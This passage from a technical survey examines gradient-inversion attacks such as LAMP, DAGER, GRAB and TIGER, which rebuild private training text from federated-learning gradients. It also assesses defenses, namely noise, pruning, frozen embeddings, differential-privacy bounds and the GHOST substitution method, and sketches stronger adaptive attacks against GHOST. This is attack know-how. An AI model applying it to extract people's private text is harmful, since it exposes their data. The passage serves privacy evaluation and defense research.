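| Noise, ε = 1 | 16.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pruning barely protects the list of words. Each word has a row of 768 numbers, and pruning hides the word only if it removes all 768. At 99.99% pruning, only about 11,700 of GPT-2's 117 million entries remain, yet 90% of the tokens still had at least one.

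Noise worked much better for the same loss of quality. At a perplexity of about 12.8, pruning left every token exposed, while noise hid 83% of them. With noise, no row is exactly zero any more, so the attacker can't just pick out the nonzero ones. Gupta and colleagues instead looked at the largest entry in each row and kept the word if that entry exceeded

$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt{2\log d} \approx 3.6\,\sigma$$

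where $d = 768$ is the length of the row. Pure noise seldom produces an entry much larger than this.

Gupta and colleagues recommended freezing the embeddings, which reduces precision and recall to zero by construction. The effect on perplexity depends on whether the model already has good word vectors. When training started from pretrained GPT-2, freezing raised perplexity from 11.40 to 11.48 on Wikipedia text and from 7.09 to 7.30 on Enron emails. When training started from random weights, freezing raised it from 27.31 to 118.69 on Wikipedia text and from 15.16 to 69.17 on Enron emails, because the word vectors stayed random throughout training.

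A recall of zero shows only that this attack no longer has its starting point. It doesn't measure protection against attacks that use other parts of the gradient, and several of those existed within two years. LAMP, which appeared the same year, ignores the embedding gradients. Balunović and colleagues assume that clients freeze the position and word vectors and that the model's transformer layers have no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), because earlier researchers had shown that these vectors and bias terms can reveal text. LAMP still scored 89.6 on single CoLA sentences. GRAB and DAGER don't need the embedding gradients either.

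A client could freeze more layers. Feng and colleagues suggest training only the layers that the client adds on top of the pretrained model, such as the final classification layer, or at least adding noise only to those layers. They did not test the idea, but gradients in those layers are larger, so the model might tolerate stronger noise. Training only the added layers would remove the attention gradients that DAGER needs. But if each gradient comes from a single text, the gradient of a final linear layer is that text's summary vector multiplied by one number per class. The server would still learn the vector's direction, which can reveal a lot about the text.

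### Noise and rounding on a newer model

Most of these tests used models from 2018 and 2019. *TIGER*, published in June 2026, includes tests on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google with about 4 billion parameters.

The new attack starts from the same algebra as DAGER, which keeps a word if its vector lies, within a tiny tolerance, inside the space that an attention layer's gradient reveals. Noise pushes that space slightly out of place, so correct words fail DAGER's test. The attack in *TIGER* has no pass mark. For each position it starts with a random vector and adjusts it to reduce

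$$\ell = \sum_{l=1}^{15} \left\lVert \hat z_l - \hat z_l P_l \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_l$ is the vector that reaches layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $P_l$ projects a vector onto the space that the gradient of layer $l$ reveals. Each term is the squared distance between the vector and that space. The attack sums these terms over 15 layers to combine many weak hints. It runs 3,000 steps from each of 500 random starts, keeps the best result and looks up the nearest word. The attacker must know the number of texts and their lengths, but not their labels.

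The researchers took 16-token passages from Wikipedia and added noise to the gradients without clipping them. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores of the new attack.

| Texts per gradient | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 63.6 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

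DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero at every noise level. It also fell to zero when the client rounded its gradients to BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, while the new attack fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 with four texts.

DAGER's scores of zero may partly reflect its settings. *TIGER* kept the first-layer tolerance at 0.00001, the value from DAGER's original paper, which is as small as the weakest noise added. An attacker who expected noise would loosen the tolerance. *AEGIS* reports that even large noise does not stop attacks that recover text algebraically. *TIGER* therefore compares an attack designed for noise with one that probably wasn't adapted to it, and the best score DAGER could reach is above zero.

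Noise protects a batch much more than a single text. With 128 tokens in total and noise of 0.00005, ROUGE-1 was 91.2 for one text of 128 tokens and 39.7 for eight texts of 16 tokens each. In a model that reads from left to right, the attack rebuilds each text one word at a time, and every correct word helps with the next. The hardest step is finding the first word of each text, which the attack must do eight times for a batch of eight.

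This step-by-step recovery doesn't work on BERT-type models. On EmbeddingGemma, a BERT-type model with 300 million parameters, noise of 0.00001 lowered the new attack's ROUGE-1 from 90.8 to 48.1 for a single text and from 60.3 to 22.3 for a batch of 16. With the same noise, LAMP scored 5.9 on the single text and 22.9 on the batch. Because LAMP's score rose with the batch size, it probably came from common words and lucky matches, so the new attack's similar score of 22.3 is probably no better than guessing.

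### Is any setting both safe and useful?

No setting in these tests protects a client that sends the gradient of one short text at a time. Text reconstructed from Gemma's gradients still scored 71.1 on ROUGE-1 at the strongest noise in the attack tests. On BERT, noise ruined the classifier at levels too low to stop the GRAB attack.

Noise combined with larger batches is more promising. *TIGER* tested how much noise Gemma could tolerate by fine-tuning it on FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented facts, and giving it a multiple-choice test. Accuracy barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, and it approached random guessing at 1. The paper tested its attack only up to 0.001, where the attack scored 19.4 with eight texts per gradient, probably close to what guessing would score on such text. A client could apparently add ten times as much noise without harming the model. Gupta and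 colleagues' results for GPT-2 also support this combination. With 16 sentences per batch and ε = 10, perplexity rose by 12% and the attacker found 17% of the tokens.

It is too early to call these settings safe, because Gupta and colleagues' test looks only at the largest entry in each row and so misses words whose signal is spread out. Suppose every entry in a word's row is half the size of the noise. No single entry would stand out, but the sum of the 768 squared entries would be about five standard deviations above its average under noise alone, so a test based on that sum would find the word.

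The attacks also use one gradient at a time, whereas a client trains on the same text repeatedly. An attacker with $k$ noisy gradients of the same batch could combine them and reduce the effective noise by a factor of up to $\sqrt{k}$. A hundred gradients with noise of 0.001 could then reveal about as much as one with noise of 0.0001. For two texts on Gemma, ROUGE-1 is 38.1 at the higher noise level and 49.6 at the lower. Shuffling the data between rounds makes this harder, but a client with few documents will still repeat batches.

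Unlike LAMP, the attack on Gemma also did not use a language model to fill in missing words and fix their order. *TIGER* lists this as future work.

These figures may also understate the harm to the model. A multiple-choice test can miss a moderate loss of quality, and a noise level that is harmless for Gemma may harm another model. Noise of 0.01 reduced BERT's MCC by a third but barely affected Gemma's accuracy, because the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradients and how much of it averages out during training. A client needs to check both before using a noise level from a paper.

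Freezing the embeddings of a pretrained model raised perplexity by at most 3% in Gupta and colleagues' tests, so clients have little reason not to do it, even though it stops only the simplest attacks. A client that prunes its gradients to save bandwidth should assume that the pruned gradients leak as much information as the full ones.

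## What does a differential privacy guarantee say about reconstruction?

The noise results so far apply to particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn from noisy gradients using any attack, including future ones. The protection this gives against reconstruction depends on the amount of noise and on how easily the attacker could have guessed the text without the gradients.

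### The definition

A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The output is everything the observer sees, such as all the noisy gradients of a training run. If ε and δ are both 0, the output is equally likely with or without the record, so nobody can learn anything about the record from it. A larger ε allows the two probabilities to differ more. δ allows for rare outputs that break this limit and should be well below one divided by the number of records.

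Suppose an attacker knows that a client used one of two datasets, each equally likely, that differ in a single record. With δ = 0, the attacker can pick the right one with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This bound is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8, which is why many researchers want ε to be close to 1.

Protection also depends on what counts as a record. If Anna's diagnosis appears in five reports and the guarantee covers one report with ε = 2, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10 for all five together. Some guarantees therefore cover everything one person contributed.

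DP-SGD provides this guarantee by changing each training step. It picks each record with probability $q$, clips each record's gradient to length $C$, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde g = \sum_{z \in B} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla \ell(z)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, C^2\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise multiplier σ gives the noise as a multiple of the clipping limit. After $T$ steps, ε is roughly $q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}/\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves ε. This approximation is inaccurate when the noise is very small.

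### Who adds the noise

Suppose 10,000 clients each send a gradient clipped to length 1, and the training plan requires noise with standard deviation 5 in their sum. Either the clients or a trusted party can add this noise, and the choice greatly affects how well each client is protected from a curious server.

| Who adds noise | Noise on each update before summing | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
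| A trusted party, after adding up the updates | 0 | 5 |
| Each client, a small share | 0.05 | 5 |
| Each client, the full amount | 5 | 500 |

In central differential privacy, a trusted party adds the noise. That party receives exact gradients and could run any of the attacks in the previous sections, so the guarantee covers only people who see the noisy sums or the finished model. If the clients split the noise instead, each update carries noise of only 0.05, the highest level in the tests of GRAB, so the clients also need a way to keep the server from seeing individual updates. For the noise alone to protect a client against a server that reads its gradient, each client must add the full amount. This is local differential privacy, and in the example it makes the noise in the sum 100 times larger.

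Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, explain why local privacy requires so much data. Each client must make its gradient hard to distinguish from any other gradient a client might have sent, however rare. In the worst case, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is in the millions even for a small language model. They propose a compromise with two layers. Each phone adds noise with a large ε, which is enough to stop a curious employee who knows little about the user from reconstructing the data. A central guarantee with a small ε protects against outsiders who know more.

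### An ε in the billions

Feng and colleagues also calculated ε for each noise level when they tested GRAB, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column below is a separate calculation that counts each sentence twice, because BERT made two training passes over the data. This calculation assumes that the noise level is a multiple of the clipping limit.

| Noise level | Published ε | ε if each sentence counts twice |
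|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11 billion | 1.0 million |
| 0.002 | 2.75 billion | 250,000 |
| 0.005 | 438 million | 41,000 |
| 0.01 | 108 million | 11,000 |
| 0.02 | 25.5 million | 2,800 |
| 0.05 | 2.37 million | 540 |

The published values fit a standard accounting method that counts almost the full privacy loss from about 20,000 training steps against every sentence, although each sentence is used in only about two. The values are therefore probably thousands of times too high. Even the lower figures don't provide a usable guarantee. At ε = 540, an output can be up to $e^{540}$ (a number with 235 digits) times as likely with a record as without it. Adding noise with DP-SGD does not by itself make training private in any useful sense, and a paper that reports "DP-SGD" without an ε omits the most important number.

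### From ε to a chance of success

An attacker needs more than one bit of information to reconstruct a secret, so a given ε protects better against reconstruction than against a test of whether a record was present. This is easy to prove when δ = 0.

Let $\pi(z)$ be the probability that the secret is $z$, as far as the attacker knows before seeing anything. Let κ be the largest of these probabilities, which is the chance that the best blind guess is right. Write $D_z$ for the dataset with secret $z$ and $D_0$ for the same dataset with a dummy record in its place. If the attacker's guess is a function $R$ of the output, then

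$$P[\text{success}] = \sum_z \pi(z)\,P[R(M(D_z)) = z] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\sum_z \pi(z)\,P[R(M(D_0)) = z] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$$

The first inequality is the definition of differential privacy. In the sum after it, the output comes from a dataset without the secret, so it gives the attacker no information about the secret, and the attacker's guess is right with probability at most κ. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove a version that also covers approximate reconstructions and holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

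The table applies the limit to two secrets. One is a random four-digit code, with a blind-guess chance of 1 in 10,000. The other is a 20-token sentence with a blind-guess chance of 10⁻²⁰, the probability that a language model with a perplexity of 10 would assign to a typical sentence of that length.

| ε | Four-digit code, at most | 20-token sentence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
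| 8 | 30% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10 | no limit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 30 | no limit | 1 in 10 million |
| 50 | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 8, an attacker has essentially no chance of recovering the sentence word for word but could have up to a 30% chance of learning the code. For $n$ equally likely secrets, Balle and colleagues also cite a slightly tighter limit of $e^{\varepsilon}/(n+e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, which is 23% for the code. This limit cannot be lowered without knowing more about the noise, because a client that reports its true code with exactly that probability, and otherwise a different code chosen at random, satisfies the definition at ε = 8.

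The two secrets can appear in the same text. If the sentence is "The code for the back door of the clinic is 4821" and the attacker can guess everything but the number, the limit for the code applies. The same is true of a medical report in which everything but the diagnosis is standard wording. If the attacker has narrowed the diagnosis to 100 equally likely options, even the tighter formula allows a success rate of up to 35% at ε = 4. A loose ε can therefore stop an attack that reconstructs whole reports and still leave the most sensitive word exposed.

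The limit also depends on what counts as success. If success means a ROUGE-1 score above 0.3, which a blind guess of common words can reach, κ is large and the limit is useless at almost any ε.

### Limits for Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise never satisfies the definition with δ = 0, so the formula above doesn't apply to DP-SGD directly. For Gaussian noise it is easier to work with ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A record that takes part in $T$ noisy sums has $\rho = T/(2\sigma^2)$. Balle and colleagues show that if ρ is less than $\ln(1/\kappa)$,

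$$P[\text{success}] \le \exp\!\Big(-\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)}-\sqrt{\rho}\big)^2\Big)$$

For the strongest noise in the GRAB tests, with each sentence used twice, ρ is 400. The limit then restricts reconstruction only for texts with a blind-guess chance below about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which corresponds to about 174 tokens at a perplexity of 10. CoLA sentences are far shorter, so the limit does not rule out recovering them. To push the chance of recovering the 20-token sentence from one gradient below 1%, the client would need noise of about 0.15. The four-digit code would need about 0.8. At 0.05, BERT had lost two-thirds of its MCC.

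Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derive a tighter limit on reconstruction from the exact distribution of the noisy gradients and check it with an attack. The attacker sees every noisy gradient, knows that the target is one of ten images, and picks the image whose gradient overlaps most with the noisy gradients. The attack does almost as well as the limit allows, so in this setting the limit can't be much lower.

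They also found that ε alone does not determine how much an attacker can reconstruct. They trained for 100 steps at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, varying the share of the data used in each step. With 1% of the data per step, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack reached about 15%. With 99% per step, and more noise to keep ε the same, the bound was about 35% and the attack reached about 32%. Blind guessing would have succeeded 10% of the time. Two federated systems with the same ε may therefore leak different amounts.

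Converting ε into a risk can also make a guarantee look worse than it is. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use the full curve of an attacker's possible error rates instead of a single ε. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard calculation puts the limit on an attacker's gain over a blind guess at 99 percentage points. Their method lowers this limit to 52 points. The same reasoning lets a developer reach a chosen level of risk with about 20% less noise, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in a sentiment test with GPT-2.

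### Limits on the size of the error

Other limits describe how far off the attacker's reconstruction must be. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, treat the attacker as a statistician who estimates an unknown number from noisy data. If the number lies between 0 and $M$ and the estimate is right on average, its expected squared error is at least

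$$\frac{M^2}{4\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}$$

This ε is from Rényi differential privacy, a related definition, but the result also holds for ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the typical error is at least about 20 years, which hides a lot. At ε = 8, this lower bound falls below one year. Guo and colleagues also give a version based on Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the output depends on one record. This version weakens more slowly as the noise decreases, and it gives a separate estimate for each record, which helps identify the people most at risk.

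Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, apply the same idea to a shared gradient. For any attack on data with $d$ dimensions, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{d^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr} J_F(x)\big] + d\,\lambda_1(J_P)}$$

$J_F$ measures how much the defended gradient reveals about the data $x$, and $\lambda_1(J_P)$, the largest eigenvalue of a second matrix, measures how much the attacker knew beforehand. The formula doesn't depend on which attack is used, so a client can use it to choose a defense without running an attack. The paper uses it to set the amount of noise for each parameter, adding more where the gradient reacts strongly to the data and less where the gradient is large and training depends on it. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, this protected the images better than uniform noise and did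 less harm to the model.

Neither result transfers easily to text. Both concern squared error in continuous data such as pixels, but an attacker whose word vector is slightly off can still recover the exact word. They also bound only the average error, which can be large even if the attack reconstructs a few records perfectly.

### Measuring recovery at each ε

The limits describe the worst case, and actual attacks usually recover much less than the limits allow. Faustini and colleagues measured how much text Decepticons and LAMP recovered at privacy budgets from ε = 10⁶ down to 1. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the CoLA grammar sentences and on SST-2 film reviews. The noise column applies to LAMP on CoLA, and the other tests used slightly different noise values for the same ε.

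| ε | Noise multiplier | Decepticons, GPT-2, CoLA | LAMP, BERT, CoLA | LAMP, BERT, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

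LAMP had almost entirely stopped working by ε = 100, where the formulas for short secrets guarantee no protection. Decepticons failed with even a little noise, although its server can tamper with the model and LAMP's can't. Decepticons was designed for exact gradients, so its low scores reflect the attack's fragility more than the protection the noise provides. Unlike GRAB, LAMP wasn't adapted to noise here either, so its scores may also understate what an attacker could recover.

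The ε column also depends on how the researchers trained the model. They calculated the noise for a run that trains only the top of the network (592,130 parameters for BERT and 3,072 for GPT-2). Decepticons reads gradients from much larger layers, which would stay frozen in such a run. The accuracy and recovery scores therefore apply to different updates.

Faustini and colleagues wanted a common scale for comparing kinds of noise whose ε values have different meanings. They first tried membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given text was in the training data. These attacks barely beat chance even without noise, except on deliberately overtrained models, so they couldn't distinguish strong privacy from weak. Recovery scores were more useful because, at least for LAMP, they fell steadily as the noise increased. The researchers used these scores to compare ordinary Gaussian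 noise with noise that changes only a gradient's direction, and each did better in some settings.

### What the guarantee costs

In the same study, accuracy on SST-2 fell from above 80% without noise to below 70% at the strictest settings, while BERT's accuracy on long film reviews stayed at around 80% throughout. The loss also varies among newer models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with and without differential privacy on several downstream scores. At ε = 3, Gemma-2-2B lost between 4% and 13% on the four scores where higher is better, while LLaMA-3.2-1B lost between 16% and 53%. Loosening the guarantee for Gemma to ε = 8 recovered only a small part of the loss.

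Pretraining can also be private. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, and its developers acknowledge that it is still less useful than comparable models without the guarantee. A less demanding option is to pretrain on public text and add noise only when training on the private text. The choice of public text then matters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports that a better mix of public sources lowered GPT-2 Medium's perplexity on math web pages by about 13% at ε = 1. With the standard mix, relaxing ε from 1 to 5 made almost no difference.

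Perplexity can hide the loss of utility from privacy, or even make it look like a gain. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), a model trained on clinical text without differential privacy had a perplexity of 180 on 50 general sentences, while the private versions had between 119 and 122 at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. The paper reports this as a utility score of about 150%, but the test sentences had no clinical content and the non-private model had overfitted to clinical text. The noise probably kept the private models from learning much, which preserved their general English. A test on unseen clinical notes would better measure what the hospital would lose.

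Fluent text can also be wrong. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned at ε = 16 with models fine-tuned without differential privacy. The private models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but they had a lower average FactScore, which measures how many of the claims in a text are correct. Someone choosing ε by perplexity alone might not notice this loss of accuracy.

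The best evidence from a deployed system comes from Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for training its language models. In the old system, phones computed gradients themselves. In the new one, they encrypt their training text and upload it to secure hardware that runs only published code and adds the noise, so the people who operate the training see neither text nor gradients. The old system had to wait for phones to be charging and on WiFi, and it used some phones much more often than others. The new system can schedule every phone's data evenly. For an English model after 5,000 rounds, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to reach ρ = 0.232, compared with 9.54 in the old system.

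In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a new model with ρ = 0.215 matched the production model (ρ = 0.641) on typing speed and on how often people changed the suggestions. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3. By the formula of Balle and colleagues, someone who sees the released models has at most a 0.13% chance of recovering a four-digit code from one phone with the new model and 0.68% with the production model, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess.

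Gboard shows that a small language model can have a meaningful guarantee without becoming noticeably worse, but few organisations have its advantages. The training drew on millions of phones, so the noise was small compared with the sum of 6,500 updates in each round. The largest Gboard model so far has 10 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the smallest GPT-2. A handful of hospitals fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters would have far fewer records, so the same guarantee would require more noise relative to the updates.

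## Can replacing the words protect the text and keep the model useful?

A client can alter its text before computing the gradient, instead of adding noise to the gradient or pruning it afterward. The client then computes an exact gradient on the altered text, so even a perfect attack recovers only that version. GHOST, a defense that Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces every token with a different one, chosen so that the sentence reads as nonsense to a person but produces nearly the same internal vectors in the model. Feng also led the work on the GRAB attack.

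### Finding a substitute for every token

The client first goes through the whole vocabulary. For each token $t$, it lists the 70 tokens whose embedding vectors point in the most similar directions. Such neighbors often have similar meanings, so the client removes a neighbor $t'$ if any of three rules applies:

1. More than 10% of the nearest neighbors of $t$ and $t'$ are the same.
2. $t$ is also among the 70 nearest neighbors of $t'$.
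3. $t$ and $t'$ are forms of the same dictionary word, such as "went" and "go".

The tokens that remain are the allowed substitutes. If none remain, the client lengthens the list by 10 and tries again.

Suppose the private sentence is "Anna stopped taking her lithium". Among the possible substitutes for "stopped", rule 3 removes "stops", and rules 1 and 2 would probably remove "halted". Rule 2 doesn't remove every neighbor, because one token can be among another's nearest neighbors without the reverse being true. The town nearest to a remote farm, for example, may have 70 villages closer to it than the farm. Many of GHOST's substitutes are probably like that town, among the original token's nearest neighbors only because few tokens are close to the original.

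The client then chooses among the allowed substitutes for each sentence. It looks for the sequence $t'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \text{MSE}\big(h^{(i)}(t),\, h^{(i)}(t')\big)$$

Here $t$ is now the whole original sequence, $h^{(i)}$ is the hidden states, the vectors that layer $i$ produces, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The client starts with random substitutes, then tries every allowed token at each position in turn and keeps the best. It repeats this until the sum barely changes. With up to 70 candidates per position, a 20-token sentence can take 1,400 runs of the model per pass, but the client runs this search only once, before training.

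GHOST has some advantages over noise. The client trains on the same substituted sentence in every round, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging many gradients. The protection doesn't depend on large batches, and a server that tampers with the model to extract more text still recovers only the substitutes.

### What the attacks recovered

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned 21 models with GHOST. Nine were classifiers from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, trained on film reviews, tweets and Yahoo questions. The other twelve were GPT-2, Llama and Gemma models, trained on Enron emails, Australian legal texts and news.

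They ran gradient inversion attacks on only eight of these models. DAGER's code supports just four of the generative models. GRAB supports all nine classifiers, but they report attacks only on the four BERT models. They used DLG, TAG, LAMP and GRAB on the four BERT models, and also used DAGER on one of them. They used only DAGER on GPT-2 and three Llama models. For each dataset, they attacked 64 sentences with one gradient per sentence. The recovered text had a ROUGE-1 between 0.01 and 0.08 with GHOST, compared with up to 1.00 without a defense.

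These scores don't mean the attacks failed. The attack in *DAGER* (2024) relies on the low-rank structure of an attention layer's gradient. GHOST leaves that structure intact, so DAGER should recover a sentence with replaced words about as well as any other. The results for the Enron emails support this.

| Model | ROUGE-1 of DAGER, no defense | ROUGE-1 of DAGER, GHOST | ROUGE-1 between substituted and original text | Perplexity, no defense | Perplexity, GHOST |
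|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 11.05 | 19.12 |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.42 | 5.64 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 6.45 | 11.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 6.53 | 10.89 |

In all three text collections, the attack's score is within 0.02 of the overlap between the substituted and original texts. The privacy score therefore measures how far the substitutes are from the original words, not how much the attack recovered.

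GHOST replaces every token with a different one, so a score near zero is almost guaranteed. The score is even lower than someone could get by guessing common words. An attacker would never submit the substituted text as a guess at the original, so privacy depends on how well the attacker can recover the original from it.

### Three headline figures from different models

The paper's abstract gives GHOST's best results as a recovery rate of 1%, an F1 of 0.92 and a perplexity of 5.45, but no single model achieved all three. Only a BERT classifier had a recovery rate as low as 1% under attack; the rate for generative models was never below 2%. The BERT models reached an F1 of at most 0.85 with GHOST, so the 0.92 belongs to a RoBERTa or DeBERTa model, and nobody ran an inversion attack on those. The perplexity of 5.45 comes from Llama-2-7b on legal text, where it was 3.76 without a defense.

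The full ranges are much wider. F1 was 0.43 to 0.92 with GHOST and 0.64 to 0.94 without it. Perplexity was 5.45 to 58.65 with GHOST and 3.30 to 11.05 without it. The worst perplexity came from a model that was not tested against an inversion attack. On the four generative models that were, GHOST raised perplexity by 26% to 73%, depending on the model and the text.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four BERT models. Accuracy is safer than F1 here because a classifier that ignores the film reviews can still get an F1 of 0.70.

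| Test set | No defense | Noise of 0.05 | 99% pruning | GHOST | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 67.0% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 50% |
| Tweets | 74.5% | 56.0% | 68.5% | 61.3% | 33% |
| Yahoo questions | 65.0% | 44.3% | 59.8% | 56.5% | 10% |

GHOST lowers accuracy by 8 to 13 points on average, more than pruning does and much less than this amount of noise does. BERT-large-uncased did considerably worse than the other models, falling from 66% to 47% on the Yahoo questions.

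A client can't do much to recover that quality. Feng and colleagues varied the length of the neighbor list for GPT-2 on the Enron emails. Perplexity was 18.0 with 10 neighbors per token and 19.2 with 90, compared with 11.05 for the undefended model, so most of the loss comes from replacing the words at all. The researchers interpret the small difference as a sign that GHOST is robust to its settings, which is true, but it also means that GHOST has in effect a single operating point.

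It is also unclear how much fine-tuning on substituted text helped the generative models. GHOST returns altered text, and in next-word training the text also serves as the label, so the model presumably learns to predict the substitutes. It might then predict real emails worse than it did before fine-tuning. The perplexities before fine-tuning would show whether this happened, but they are too high to be believable.

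### What the three rules add

Feng and colleagues removed parts of GHOST to see what each one does. They fine-tuned BERT-base-uncased on film reviews with different combinations of rules and methods for choosing a substitute. "Closest" means the allowed token nearest to the original.

| Rules | Choice of substitute | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Matching hidden states (GHOST) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
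| All three | Closest | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All three | Random | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| None | Matching hidden states | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| None | Closest | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| None | Random | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without any rules, the closest token may be a synonym or another form of the same word. Someone who read "Anna quits takes his lithium" would learn almost everything. Substitution without rules still has the same ROUGE-1 as GHOST, 0.02. Only METEOR, which gives credit for stems and synonyms, is higher, at 0.20 compared with 0.03 for GHOST. ROUGE, the paper's main privacy score, therefore doesn't distinguish GHOST from a substitution that hides very little.

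METEOR scores suggest that the rules remove similar words. With matched hidden states, the rules lowered accuracy by about 5 points, but the test set has only 200 sentences, so that difference could be chance. Matching the hidden states clearly helps, because accuracy was 19 points lower with random substitutes.

Feng and colleagues also had ten volunteers rate how close in meaning 50 substituted sentences were to the originals. The average was 1.43 on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 5 (almost identical), and the raters mostly agreed with one another. This is better evidence than ROUGE that a person learns little from reading the substituted text.

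An attacker can use a model to read the text, though. Three of the four BERT models trained only on substituted Yahoo questions identified the topic of ordinary questions about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The substituted questions must therefore still contain information about their topics, which GHOST is designed to preserve because the model needs it for training. A server that recovered the substituted text could probably train a classifier to sort a client's sentences by topic, or by another property such as the kind of illness they discuss. Neither ROUGE nor the volunteers' ratings would detect this leak, and Feng and colleagues did not test for it.

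### Working back to the original words

The paper's adaptive attacks assume that the attacker has the complete substituted text and knows all of GHOST's settings. The attacker can then repeat the vocabulary search and find, for each substitute, every token it could have replaced. Feng and colleagues tried four ways of choosing among these candidates:

- drawing one at random, with more similar tokens more likely
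- taking the most similar token
- taking the token of median similarity
- averaging the candidates' vectors and taking the token closest to the average

In their fifth attack, they ran GHOST on public text from a similar domain and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to turn the substituted text back into the original. The public text for the film reviews, for example, was another collection of film reviews.

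The table gives ROUGE-1 for some of the cases where the attacks did best, along with Llama-2-7b, where they did poorly.

| Model and text | Substituted text | Random draw | Most similar | Median | Average vector | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased, Yahoo | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3b, legal | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
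| Gemma-2-9b, news | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7b, Enron | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The highest score over all models and datasets was 0.29, and Feng and colleagues conclude that GHOST withstands even an attacker who knows everything about it. That score is low enough that guessing common words might match it. But the best attack on the Yahoo questions did recover some phrases, since it also had a ROUGE-2 of 0.10, which guessing rarely produces. The attacks that look up candidates did several times better on Llama-3.2-3b than on Llama-3-8b, so a client can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

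These attacks could be stronger. The first four choose each word without considering the rest of the sentence. The fine-tuned Llama model uses context but not the candidate lists. An attacker could use both by looking for the most fluent sentence that contains only listed candidates.

A rough calculation suggests that this could work well. Each token has at most about 70 substitutes, so an average token can stand in for at most about 70 originals. Suppose each of the $n$ positions in a sentence has $c$ candidates out of a vocabulary of size $|V|$. A language model with perplexity PPL treats roughly $\text{PPL}^n$ sentences of that length as plausible. If the candidate lists were random, the number of wrong but plausible sentences that fit all the lists would be about

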